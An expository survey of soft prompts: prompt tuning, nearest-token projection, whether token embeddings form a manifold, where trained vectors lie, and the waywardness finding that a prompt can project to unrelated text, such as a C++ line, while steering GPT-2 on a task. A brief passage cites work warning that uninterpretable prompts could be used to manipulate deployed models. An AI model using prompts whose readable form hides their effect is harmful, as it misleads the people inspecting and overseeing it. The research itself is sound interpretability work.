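# Soft prompts that match no words: continuous prompt embeddings off the vocabulary manifold

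## What soft prompts are and what it means to be off the vocabulary manifold

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors placed in the input of a language model to make the model perform a task. It serves the same purpose as a written instruction, but an optimization procedure produces it by adjusting the numbers in the vectors until the model gives the right outputs on a set of training examples. The finished vectors usually match no text, and the real words nearest to them often have little to do with the task. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts that solved a task while their nearest words formed an unrelated sentence. The phrase "off the vocabulary manifold" describes vectors that match no text. It can mean several things, and the differences between them depend on how a language model takes in text.

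### Tokens, embeddings and the frozen model

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of d numbers. The embeddings form a table, the embedding matrix E, with V rows (one for each token) and d columns. In the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, V is 50,257 and d is 768, so E holds about 38.6 million numbers.

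This lookup is a matrix product. We can write a text of n tokens as a matrix X with n rows and V columns, where each row has a 1 in the column of its token and 0 everywhere else. The embedded text is then XE. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) writes the whole model as g(XE), where g is everything after the embedding layer. The function g works on any real matrix with d columns, and a soft prompt can be any such matrix, while text only produces matrices whose rows are rows of E.

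The model is frozen when its weights, including E, no longer change. A soft prompt can therefore affect a frozen model's behavior only through the input.

### Prompt tuning

Finding a good text prompt is a search over a finite but enormous set. Five tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can form about 3 × 10^23 different sequences, and no smooth path leads from one to the next, so people search by hand or with algorithms that swap tokens in and out. Prompt tuning avoids the problem by giving up tokens. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put L trainable vectors in front of the embedded input and optimized those vectors directly. The objective is to find

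P* = the P in R^(L×d) that minimizes the average, over examples (x, y) in D, of loss(M([P; x]), y)

Here M is the frozen model, D is the training set, x is an input text, and y is the desired output. The matrix [P; x] stacks the L rows of P on top of the embeddings of x. The loss is large when the model gives y a low probability. Each training step computes the loss on a batch of examples and backpropagates its gradient through the frozen layers to the input. It then updates only P, taking a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

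Lester and colleagues tried initializing P with random numbers, the embeddings of common tokens, and the embeddings of the task's answer labels (such as "true" and "false"). *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) describes starting from the embeddings of a written prompt. In every case, the optimizer can move the vectors in P away from their starting point, and the objective doesn't reward staying near a real token.

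Soft prompts are appealing because they are small, with only L × d parameters each. In Google's 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, the largest model that Lester and colleagues used, each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 5 vectors has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning, which updates every weight, would need a separate 11-billion-parameter copy of the model for each task.

Lester and colleagues trained prompts for five sizes of T5, from about 77 million parameters up, and tested them on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight English language-understanding tasks. As the models grew, prompt tuning's performance came closer to that of full tuning. At the largest size, XXL, it matched even a T5 tuned on all eight tasks together. That result used prompts of 100 vectors, or 409,600 parameters; full tuning trains more than 20,000 times as many. The largest model also did well with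 a single vector, and random starting values, which hurt the smaller models, did not lower its scores.

This result is from 2021, with a model and a benchmark of that time. The researchers first trained T5 for another 100,000 steps on continuing ordinary text, because they suspected that its original training (filling in blanked-out spans) would make it hard to steer with a prompt. They also used the same development data to decide when to stop training and to report scores, which probably inflates the scores a little. Despite the match on SuperGLUE, soft prompts are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, as Petrov et al. (2023) show in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* A soft prompt cannot change the relative weights that an attention layer gives to positions in the text. It can only push the layer's output in a fixed direction. They argue that a soft prompt can call up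 or combine skills that the model already has, but cannot teach a task that needs new attention patterns.

In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used soft prompts to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming or multi-step agent tasks. They froze the model from before reinforcement learning and trained a soft prompt of up to 256 vectors on the answers of the model from after it. The prompt recovered at least 90% of the later model's gain in 22 of 23 settings. On a 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, where d is 2,880, a 256-vector prompt has 737,280 parameters. In a separate comparison of prompt lengths on that model, 2 vectors recovered 51% of the gain and 32 vectors recovered 90%. The researchers call the single-model scores exploratory because they picked the best checkpoint using the evaluation benchmarks.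 Even so, a few dozen free vectors clearly have a large effect on a current model.

Prefix tuning, a related method that Li and Liang introduced in 2021, prepends trainable activations at every layer. Prompt tuning adds trainable vectors only at the input, and the frozen layers compute the later activations.

### Projecting a vector back to a token

The simplest attempt to read a soft prompt is nearest-token projection, which replaces each of its vectors with the closest token. "Closest" needs a definition, and three are common. For a learned vector p and token embeddings e:

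- under the dot product, the closest token is the one with the largest p·e;
- under cosine similarity, it is the one with the largest p·e / (|p| |e|), which depends only on the angle between the two vectors;
- under Euclidean distance, it is the one with the smallest |p − e|.

Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity, while Khashabi and colleagues projected with the dot product. The choice can change which token is closest. For example, suppose token A has the embedding (1, 0), token B has the embedding (2, 2), and training produced the vector p = (1, 0.1).

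| Measure | Value for A | Value for B | Projection of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product (larger is closer) | 1 | 2.2 | B |
| Cosine similarity (larger is closer) | 0.995 | 0.774 | A |
| Euclidean distance (smaller is closer) | 0.1 | 2.15 | A |

The prompt vector p is very close to A, but the dot product selects B because B's embedding is long. The squared Euclidean distance from p to a token embedding e is |p − e|² = |p|² − 2p·e + |e|². Since |p|² is the same for every token, the nearest token by Euclidean distance is the one with the largest p·e − |e|²/2. Dot-product projection omits the |e|²/2 term, which penalizes length. If all token embeddings had the same length, the three measures would always agree.

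Under the dot product, even A's own embedding projects to B, since A·A = 1 and A·B = 2. Only vectors (x, y) with x + 2y < 0 project to A, and A is not one of them. The dot product is therefore not a distance in the mathematical sense, and vectors near a token's embedding may not project to that token.

Euclidean distance has a different weakness, which is that changing a vector's length can change its nearest token. Multiplying p by ten gives (10, 1). The direction is the same, so A is still nearest by cosine similarity, but the vector now lies 9.06 from A and 8.06 from B, so B is nearest by Euclidean distance. Because a long vector may have different nearest tokens under the two measures, reports of what a soft prompt "projects to" are comparable only when they use the same one.

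### Whether token embeddings form a manifold

A manifold is a space that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension near each of its points. The surface of a sphere is a two-dimensional example. A vocabulary is a finite set of V points, which is a manifold only in the zero-dimensional sense, so it has no surface for a soft prompt to be on or off. People who speak of a vocabulary manifold mean a smooth surface with far fewer than d dimensions, from which the tokens are a sort of sample. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that data lie close to such a surface.

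In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested that hypothesis on the input embeddings of four open models. If tokens lie on a surface of dimension k, the number of tokens within radius r of a given token should grow roughly like r^k, so a plot of log count against log radius should be a straight line of slope k. A significant bend contradicts a smooth surface of constant dimension. They also tested a looser structure, the fiber bundle, which allows the slope to fall as the radius grows but never to rise.

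They rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 33 in Llemma-7B, 40 in Mistral-7B and 54 in Pythia-6.9B, with a significance level of 0.001. They rejected the fiber bundle hypothesis at a handful of tokens in three of the models and at none in Pythia. Many of the tokens that failed these tests are word fragments or can occur only at the start of a word. The estimated dimension also varied widely between tokens and between scales. For Mistral, the median was 48 at small radii and 6 at larger ones.

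These counts are small, around one token in a thousand. A single genuine violation is enough to show that the vocabulary as a whole does not lie on a smooth surface, but the test gives no information about tokens where it fails to reject. The test also assumes a limit on curvature, because a surface that bends sharply enough could still pass through all the points. Robinson and colleagues estimated that limit by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. The safest reading is that nobody has shown that token embeddings lie on a well-behaved surface, and there is decent evidence that they don't. "Manifold" here loosely means the places where token embeddings are found.

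The linear span of the token embeddings doesn't separate soft prompts from the vocabulary either. A vocabulary has many more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, so the rows of E normally span all of R^d, and any soft prompt vector can be written as a weighted sum of token embeddings if negative weights are allowed.

### Three senses of "off"

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes soft prompts as real-valued vectors outside the token alphabet. In this literal sense, almost every vector is off the vocabulary, because only V points exactly match a token. More informative claims are of three kinds: those about distance from tokens, those about region and length, and those about what happens inside the network.

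*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) argues that a soft prompt vector will probably be far from every token, because the embedding space is so large that tokens are spread thinly through it. The paper adds that the network receives only real tokens during training, so it never learns about the space between them. The argument about sparseness is sound, but it also applies to tokens. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so they are almost perpendicular, and a token may be as isolated from its neighbours as a soft prompt vector is from the vocabulary. A raw distance therefore means little unless compared with the distance from a typical token to its nearest neighbour.

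A vector can also lie in a different region from the tokens or have a different norm (length), and both properties are separate from its distance to the nearest token. The average of all token embeddings may be far from every token but still lie in the middle of the cloud of embeddings. A vector that points in exactly the same direction as a token's embedding but is ten times longer than any embedding is outside the cloud, although its cosine similarity to that token is 1. In *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues find that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and warn that comparing them directly with text may be misleading.

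The length of a prompt's vectors affects what the prompt does, at least in models that combine images and text. *Nemesis* (2024) altered trained prompt vectors for such models one position at a time. Shortening the vector at certain positions improved performance, while lengthening it could reduce performance. Projection by cosine similarity discards vector length.

The remaining sense concerns activations, the vectors that each layer of the network computes from the layer below. A soft prompt is off the manifold in this sense if it produces activations that real text does not. The position of the input vectors does not determine this. A random string of real tokens is on the vocabulary by any geometric standard, but it might still produce activations that no sentence does. The early layers could also turn an unusual input vector into ordinary activations.

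There is less evidence on activations. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) compared soft prompts with written instructions and worked examples by measuring how well a layer's activations separate categories. Separation peaked around layer 12 with both kinds of text prompt, but not with soft prompts. In the later layers, training a soft prompt raised separation at the last token above the level reached with instructions, though not to the level reached with worked examples. The paper concludes that soft prompts work through different internal mechanisms from either kind of text. However, it mainly measured the effect on the task's own text, so activations at the soft prompt's positions could be closer to or further from those of words than this comparison suggests.

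In a small study of Llama 3.2 1B, *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam (2024) started 20 vectors from various distributions, some of them away from the usual embeddings. Some of the trained vectors stayed far from the embeddings of text. Training from distant starts took longer but reached the same quality. The researchers then trained vectors in the last three layers too, and those in the last layer ended up apart from the activations of ordinary text, again with no loss of quality. The network can therefore use activations unlike those of text when someone inserts them directly, but the study does not show that a soft prompt at the input, which has to pass through all the frozen layers, produces them.

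## Where trained soft prompts end up in embedding space

Studies seem to disagree about where trained soft prompts lie. Some place them near meaningful words, while others place them well away from all text. The studies used different models and training methods, and they also measured different things. Some ranked the words nearest to each vector, while others measured how close those words are, plotted the vectors among the tokens, or studied the vectors' lengths.

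### Neighbours that form clusters

Lester and colleagues did the earliest of these analyses. For each vector of their T5 prompts, they listed the five tokens with the highest cosine similarity, which tended to be variants or synonyms of one another. One vector's neighbours were five forms of "technology" and "technological", and another's were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors drawn from the embedding space had no such clusters around them, so the researchers concluded that the prompts were learning "word-like" representations.

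Every vector has five nearest tokens, so the clusters are meaningful only because random vectors don't produce them. Related words have embeddings that point in similar directions. A vector with some component along the direction that the "technology" words share will rank all of them highly, while a random vector's nearest tokens are unrelated to each other. A cluster therefore shows that the component exists, but not how large it is. A vector can have a group of related words as its nearest tokens and still be mostly unlike any word.

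Lester and colleagues also checked whether the task's answer labels appeared near the trained vectors. When a vector started at the embedding of a label, that label was often still among its nearest neighbours after training, possibly because the vector had not moved far. But labels also appeared near vectors that had started as random numbers or as other common words, usually near several vectors at once. Lack of movement can't explain this, at least for the random starts. The researchers suggest that the prompt stores the expected answers for the model to refer to.

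Prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" as neighbours, and about 20% of BoolQ's questions fall in a nature and science category. Lester and colleagues tentatively suggest that a prompt serves partly to prime the model for a subject area. Testing this would require comparing these prompts with those for tasks that have little to do with science.

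The words nearest to the trained prompt vectors did not form an instruction when read in order. In prompts of 100 vectors, several vectors often had the same nearest words. Lester and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have more vectors than it needs, or that the model may have trouble tying information to a particular position in the prompt.

### How close the nearest word is

Zhang and colleagues measured how close soft prompt vectors were to vocabulary tokens in recent models, using the 256-vector prompts they trained to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning. After training, between 84% and 100% of the vectors were still closer to the token they started from than to any other. In five models, however, the median cosine similarity to that token was only 0.25 to 0.34, an angle of 70 to 76 degrees.

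A vector can move this far and keep its nearest token. Write the trained vector as p = e + δ, where e is the starting embedding and δ is the change that training made. If δ is perpendicular to e, the cosine similarity between p and e is

|e| / √(|e|² + |δ|²)

Suppose a trained prompt vector p is the embedding e of its initial token plus an orthogonal change δ. For the cosine similarity between p and e to equal 0.3, δ must be about 3.2 times as long as e. Most of p then comes from training, but e is still the closest match if δ doesn't point toward any other token. Projecting such a prompt onto its nearest tokens mostly returns the initialization text and misses nearly everything that training added.

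*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a similar measurement for a single vector, the embedding of a new token that was added to a model's vocabulary and trained starting from the word "thing". On Qwen and Gemma models, the embedding ended far from "thing", although "thing" was still its nearest token. On OLMo it stayed close, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. The paper compares these values with the similarity between a typical token and its nearest neighbour. Since the starting word was the same each time, the distance a vector moves seems to depend on the model.

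Sometimes the words nearest to a soft prompt are unrelated to what it does. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a research post, describes a 4-vector prompt that makes Gemma 3 4B answer concisely. Its nearest tokens were "London", a Bengali word for "of individuals", a Chinese character meaning "to intimidate" and a Korean word for "became". All had a cosine similarity of around 0.09.

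That is about what chance would produce. If V token embeddings point in random directions in d dimensions, the best match for a random vector has a cosine similarity slightly below √(2 ln V / d). Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 tokens and 2,560 embedding dimensions, so the expected value is roughly 0.09. This is a rough estimate because real token embeddings are not spread evenly. Still, this prompt's vectors seem to be no closer to their nearest words than random vectors would be. Those nearest words are also unrelated, a pattern Lester and colleagues saw around random vectors but not around trained ones.

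*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found the opposite in a model that combines images and text. It compared trained vectors with text tokens and the embeddings of small image patches. Replacing each vector with its nearest text token or nearest patch preserved most of the benefit of training on the examples used for that test. When the query left out the object's name, so that the prompt had to supply it, the vectors' nearest patches showed that object. When the query included the name, the nearest patches did not show the object, and the paper interprets the vectors as general instructions for the task.

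Most accounts of text-only models report that replacing trained vectors with their nearest tokens fails. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* states that a projected prompt loses all the gain from training. For vectors like those of Zhang and colleagues, the replacement turns each vector by more than 70 degrees, so a large loss would not be surprising.

### Starting point and learning rate

Bailey and colleagues found that soft prompts lie in different regions of embedding space from natural language. They also argue that an attacker could use prompts nobody can interpret to manipulate a deployed model. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, repeats the claim about regions and adds that soft prompts are more sensitive than text prompts to changes in direction. The survey is a secondary source, so it adds little independent support.

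The training recipe may decide which region a prompt occupies. Sedov and colleagues varied both the starting distribution and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for their 20-vector prompts on Llama 3.2 1B. Their starting distributions included:

- small random numbers centered on zero;
- a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings;
- a wider normal distribution that mostly avoided the dense center of the token cloud.

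The trained vectors ended up inside the cloud of token embeddings or well outside it, depending on the starting distribution and the learning rate. Vectors initialized with small random values, a standard method, stayed near where they began. Some vectors drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the real embeddings ended up among those embeddings, while others stayed far away and kept something of the starting distribution's shape. The researchers point out that real embeddings are sharply peaked, so a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance places many samples where there are few tokens.

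The researchers report equal quality from every start but give no table of scores, and their evidence for position is mostly visual. Many of their plots use principal component analysis (PCA), which flattens the model's 2,048-dimensional embedding space onto the two directions in which the plotted points vary most. Flattening can bring points closer together but can't push them apart. A vector that looks far from the tokens in a PCA plot is therefore at least that far away, but one that appears among them may still be distant from all of them in the other 2,046 dimensions. This makes the plots good evidence that a working soft prompt can lie outside the token cloud, but weak evidence that any of them settled near a token. A few other plots use t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours together and doesn't preserve longer distances, so the gaps in those plots are a poor guide to distance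 in the embedding space.

Sedov and colleagues present their result as contrary to that of Lester and colleagues, whom they credit with discovering "embedding collapse", a tendency of trained vectors to converge on existing tokens. But Lester and colleagues reported that the five tokens with the highest cosine similarity to a trained vector were related to one another, which does not show whether the vector moved toward those tokens or how far away it ended.

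The two studies also used very different learning rates. Lester and colleagues used 0.3 for 30,000 steps with Adafactor, an optimizer that rescales the gradient so that one step can change each number in a vector by roughly the learning rate. Their random starting values lay between −0.5 and 0.5, so a few steps could erase them. In their experiments comparing learning rates, Sedov and colleagues used 0.005 and 0.0005, which are 60 and 600 times smaller. These ratios are only a rough guide to how far the vectors could travel, because T5 and Llama have embeddings of different scales. Even so, a prompt trained with small steps is more likely to stay near where it started.

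### The length of the vectors

Prompt tuning does not limit the length of a vector. The effects of length are clearest in models that combine images and text. The experiments in *Nemesis* used CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a text for each possible class. The CoOp method replaces the fixed part of each text, such as "a photo of a", with trained vectors and keeps the class name.

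The researchers altered trained vectors in two ways on 11 image datasets and averaged the results over five runs. In one test they multiplied a vector by a constant. In the other they replaced it with random numbers, which changes both its direction and its length, so the first test gives clearer evidence about length. They named the gain from shortening vectors at certain positions the low-norm effect. It was common on ImageNet and on datasets of pets and food, and rarer on a dataset of flowers. It was also more common when the prompt was trained on fewer images per class.

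The researchers suggest overtraining as a possible cause. On a dataset of car models, the average length of the vectors rose during training, and test accuracy began to fall at around the time the length levelled off. Shortening a vector after training may therefore bring the prompt back toward an earlier, better state. The researchers leave the link between length and falling accuracy to later work.

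They then added a penalty on length to the training objective. On ImageNet this raised accuracy by 2.06 percentage points with one training image per class and by 3.84 points with two, but by only 0.38 points with 16. Prompts trained on ImageNet with a strong penalty also did better on altered versions of the dataset. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of the same kinds of objects, accuracy rose from 54.60% to 56.78%.

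Shortening the vectors does not always improve accuracy, though. On a dataset of aircraft models with 16 images per class, accuracy was 31.64% without a length penalty and about 31% with a penalty at randomly chosen positions. A second version of the method tested whether shrinking a vector helped on the current batch of images and penalized its length only if it did, which raised accuracy to about 32%. These differences are small, and the method treats excess length as a problem at some positions in some prompts.

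Research on image generators suggests a mechanism. In textual inversion, a user trains an embedding for a new word to represent something shown in a few pictures. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* finds that such embeddings grow to lengths outside the range of real tokens, while the meaning lies mainly in their direction. The model's text encoder is a pre-norm transformer, in which each layer rescales a copy of the vector to a standard length, computes an update from the copy, and adds it to the original. The size of the update therefore doesn't grow with the length of the original. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 10 by less than 6 degrees. A very long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged and takes up little information from the words around it. The position information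 that the model adds to the embedding also becomes small by comparison.

Many language models also use pre-norm layers, so long soft prompt vectors may behave similarly in these models. If so, the vectors' length would affect how a prompt combines with the text that follows it.

### Soft prompts as mixtures of tokens

A single nearest token may be too crude a description of a vector that has something in common with many words. Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, proposed describing each vector as a weighted sum of token embeddings. Their combination hypothesis states that for any soft prompt vector p there is a list of weights r, one per token, such that

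|rᵀE − p| ≤ Δ

where Δ is the distance from p to its nearest token.

The hypothesis is true of every vector, trained or random, because giving the nearest token a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0 produces a distance of exactly Δ. Usually, many exact mixtures exist too. BERT-base, the model that Ju and colleagues used, has 30,522 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers, which leaves at least 29,754 dimensions of freedom in the choice of weights. We therefore learn nothing about soft prompts from the existence of a mixture, only from whether the particular mixture that the method chooses explains what a prompt does.

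Ju and colleagues narrowed the choice by considering only the 1,500 most frequent tokens in the task's data, requiring the weights to be positive, and pushing most of them toward zero. They then looked for weights that brought the mixture close to p and gave large weights to tokens that made BERT produce similar outputs when used in place of the soft prompt. They tested the method on prompts of three vectors, mostly trained on 100 examples per class.

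| Dataset | Squared distance to nearest token | Squared distance to mixture | Accuracy with soft prompt (%) | Accuracy with nearest tokens (%) | Accuracy with mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.0026 | 0.0025 | 78.36 | 49.86 | 75.18 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.0030 | 0.0027 | 71.50 | 50.12 | 66.77 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.0036 | 0.0032 | 78.08 | 50.06 | 69.72 |
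| AGNews (news topics) | 0.0047 | 0.0043 | 86.46 | 49.55 | 74.21 |

The three review datasets have two classes, so the nearest tokens did no better there than guessing. The mixtures recovered most of the lost accuracy, but their squared distances from the soft prompts were only 4% to 11% smaller than those of the nearest tokens. Such a small change can hardly account for a gain of 17 to 25 percentage points by itself. Much of the gain probably comes from the second goal, which selects tokens by their effect on the task.

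Ju and colleagues also ran the method on prompts made of real words, where each word should receive all the weight in its own position. For the prompt "What", "exactly", "things", the words received 41%, 0.9% and 30%. Much of the weight for "exactly" went to synonyms such as "completely". The word "cat", which has no bearing on film reviews, received 1.3%, and the rest of its mixture was a jumble. The method can apparently find the general meaning of a word that matters for the task, but it can't reliably recover the word itself.

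The best evidence for the mixtures comes from a test in which the researchers kept only five tokens per vector and trained new weights for them. On SST-2, the five tokens with the largest weights in the mixture reached 74.79%, compared with 57.11% for five random tokens and 53.98% for the five nearest. The chosen tokens carry information about the task, but they may not describe the soft prompt, because task data helped to choose them.

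The mixtures for SST-2 contained words such as "taste" and "quality", which suggested that the prompt made BERT judge sentiment about any subject. To test this, Ju and colleagues ended each film review with a sentence about tasty or unpalatable food whose sentiment was the opposite of the review's. Accuracy fell from 78.36% to 52.28%, and from 86.91% to 2.53% for a prompt trained on the full dataset. The prompt evidently does not restrict BERT to opinions about films. But a contradictory final sentence might mislead BERT even if the mixture had not contained those words, so the test only weakly supports the mixture as an explanation of the prompt.

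### What accounts for the differences

Ju and colleagues may have found generic words where Lester and colleagues found clusters of synonyms partly because they used different measures. Ju and colleagues ranked tokens by Euclidean distance, and those nearest the SST-2 prompt were mostly words like "the", "his" and "of". Euclidean distance penalizes long embeddings, so when p matches no token well, the tokens with the shortest embeddings rank nearest, whatever they mean. Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity, which ignores embedding length.

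The claim about separate regions is also compatible with the clusters. Suppose a vector is several times longer than a typical token embedding and has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with "technology", while the rest of it points in a direction that no token uses. Its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity are the "technology" words, but it lies far outside the token cloud, and replacing it with "technology" would discard 91% of its squared length.

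Other results differ because the prompts were initialized differently. A vector that starts at a word and takes small steps can keep that word as its neighbour without having learned anything about it. A vector that starts at random has to acquire its neighbours during training, so the answer labels near Lester and colleagues' randomly initialized vectors are stronger evidence of learning than labels that merely persisted from initialization. The architecture probably matters as well. The clusters come from T5, which reads its input with a separate encoder, whereas Gemma, Qwen and OLMo are decoder-only models, and even among these, the distance a vector moved from "thing" varied.

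None of these studies varies the model, the starting point and the learning rate together while measuring direction, distance and length, so how much each factor contributes is unknown. The safest generalization is that a soft prompt can perform well without being near any word, and that one that is near a word may be there because it started there.

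## Soft prompts that read as arbitrary text while solving a task

Soft prompt vectors tend to stay near the words they started from, and Khashabi and colleagues deliberately tested this tendency. They picked a text unrelated to a task, then trained a soft prompt to solve the task while staying close enough to the text to project to it. They called this waywardness and claimed it is possible for any text.

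### The hypothesis and the training loss

Let T be a text of L tokens, written as a matrix with one row per token, so that TE holds its embeddings. Let P* be the best soft prompt of length L for a model M and a dataset D. The waywardness hypothesis states that for every L, M and D there is a small number Δ such that, for every text T of L tokens, some soft prompt P in R^(L×d) satisfies two conditions:

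1. |loss(P) − loss(P*)| < Δ on the test data;
2. the nearest-token projection of P is T.

The same Δ must hold for every text, including an instruction for a contradictory task, though it may depend on the model, the prompt length and the dataset. Since the hypothesis does not fix how small Δ must be, no single experiment could refute it, so the researchers set out to estimate Δ instead. In practice they relaxed both conditions by comparing accuracies instead of losses and accepting projections that differed from T by about a word.

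To find such prompts, they minimized

loss(P; D) + γ · |P − TE|² / L

The first term is the ordinary prompt-tuning loss. The second is the squared Euclidean distance between the soft prompt and the embeddings of the target text, averaged over positions. The weight γ sets the balance between them. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary prompt tuning, while a very large γ keeps the prompt very close to the target text, where it does the task badly. The prompt's ability to solve the task must therefore come from its displacement from the text. The researchers found that γ = 0.01 gave a reasonable balance for every dataset and text.

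The penalty measures Euclidean distance, but the projection uses the dot product, so a soft prompt near the target text doesn't necessarily project to it. This mismatch seems to have caused little trouble with GPT-2, since the projections matched the targets almost completely under strong penalties.

### Five tasks and 62 unrelated texts

The main experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and five classification datasets. SST-2 and SST-5 contain film reviews labeled with two and five grades of sentiment, respectively. AGNews contains news articles on four topics, Subj contains subjective and objective sentences, and TREC contains questions labeled with one of six answer types.

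Of the 62 target texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks from the Natural Instructions collection. The other 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The researchers chose texts that shared few or no words with a description of the real task. With three random seeds, there were 930 combinations of dataset, text and seed. Each prompt trained for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. For comparison, they also trained prompts of the same lengths with γ = 0. Both kinds of prompt started at the embeddings of the target text.

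They scored each projection by prompt F1, which measures its word overlap with the target, ignoring punctuation and articles. If the target has n words, the projection has m, and they share c, then F1 is 2c/(n + m). If both have 19 words and differ in one, F1 is 2 × 18 / (19 + 19), or 94.7%.

| Dataset | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Relative drop (%) | Prompt F1 (%) |
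|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 94.2 |
| AGNews | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 97.4 |
| Subj | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 95.9 |
| TREC | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3 | 86.1 |

The drops are relative to the accuracy without a penalty, so the 2.0% drop for SST-5 is a loss of one percentage point. Over the five datasets, the drop averages 1.4% and the F1 averages 94.3%.

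TREC is the outlier, with an F1 of 86%, or about two wrong words in a text of 14, and the largest loss of accuracy. The researchers suspected that effective prompts for TREC are hard to train. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) had similar trouble in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, where they trained soft prompts for the same five datasets on two Llama models and left TREC out of their results because of its low accuracy.

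On every dataset, accuracy fell more when the prompt was held to an instruction (about 2.2% on average) than when it was held to a random sentence (about 0.6%). On four of the five datasets, the prompts held to instructions also matched their targets more closely, and the larger drop may simply be a result of that closer match. An instruction for a different task may also still interfere slightly after training has moved the vectors away from it. In that case, the meaning of the nearby text would have a small influence on the prompt.

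### A line of C++ that grades film reviews

One of the random targets is a C++ function called "clamp", which keeps a number within a given range. It returns the nearest limit if the number is outside the range, and otherwise the number itself. It computes this with `std::max(min_val, std::min(max_val, val))`.

Khashabi and colleagues started a soft prompt at the embeddings of a line of code and trained it on SST-5. Replacing each vector in one trained prompt with its nearest token still gave the complete original line, yet the prompt made GPT-2 grade film reviews with 50.5% accuracy. Guessing would give about 20% on five roughly equal classes, and the average prompt trained without a penalty reached 50.3%.

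Other prompts for the same target matched it less exactly. One had the word "terrible" in place of a comma and reached 52.0% accuracy. Another had "terrible" in place of the comma and "This" in place of the closing brace, and reached 53.3%. Prompt F1 ignores punctuation, so these replacements count as extra words. The target has 11 words by this measure and the first projection has 12, so its F1 is 2 × 11 / 23, or 95.7%.

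"Terrible" is connected to the task because it is one of the SST-5 classes, which *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) lists as terrible, bad, neutral, good and great. In another prompt, held close to a sentence about passive sheep, the sheep became "terrible sheep". In a prompt for sorting news articles, "Category" replaced "and". Lester and colleagues had found answer labels near ordinary soft prompt vectors, so the task loss may push some vectors toward such words strongly enough to overcome the penalty that keeps the prompt close to its text.

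A visible label word isn't necessary, since the prompt that projected exactly to the C++ line also worked. Its vectors may have moved in the same direction, but not far enough to change their nearest tokens. Some of the other wrong words, such as "Messi" and "GoPro", have no clear connection to the tasks. The paper prints too few examples to show how often the replacements are labels.

Most of the changed words in these examples are near the end of the prompt. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) suggests that this position may matter, although it studied prompts made of real tokens. It replaced the tokens in machine-generated prompts one at a time. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that preserved the prompt's effect, and many were filler that hundreds of other tokens could replace, but changing the last token almost always ruined the result. If soft prompts also concentrate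 their effect in a few positions, most of the vectors could stay at the target text with little loss of accuracy. A direct test would reset the vectors to their target embeddings one at a time and measure the loss of accuracy after each change.

### Penalty strength, prompt length and model size

The researchers varied γ from 0 to 0.03 on SST-2 and AGNews, using the 32 instructions as targets. Increasing γ raised prompt F1 and lowered accuracy, but they could bring F1 close to 100% with a relative drop in accuracy of less than 1%.

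Prompt length mattered more. In tests on AGNews with prompts of 4, 7, 14, 28 and 56 tokens at γ = 0.01, F1 was below 60% at four tokens and near 100% from 14 tokens up, with little loss of accuracy at those longer lengths. Longer prompts were more accurate with and without the penalty, and the accuracy gap between the two tended to shrink as prompts got longer.

Part of this effect comes from how F1 is calculated. Two wrong words out of four give an F1 of 50%, while two out of 56 give 96%. But two out of 14 would give only 86%, well below what the researchers found at that length, so longer prompts must also have kept more of their words. A stronger penalty can't explain this, because the formula divides the squared distance by the prompt length L, making the pull on each vector 14 times stronger in a prompt of 4 tokens than in one of 56. The short prompts lost their words despite the stronger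 pull, probably because each vector had to contribute more to solving the task. The researchers also suggest that very short prompts are not expressive enough to both solve the task and match the text.

They also tested four sizes of GPT-2 on SST-2, with the 30 random sentences as targets. For each size they chose a γ that kept F1 above 98%. The relative drop in accuracy was 1.2% for the smallest model (124 million parameters), 0.5% to 0.7% for Medium and Large, and 0.2% for XL (1.5 billion). They conclude that waywardness is greater in larger models.

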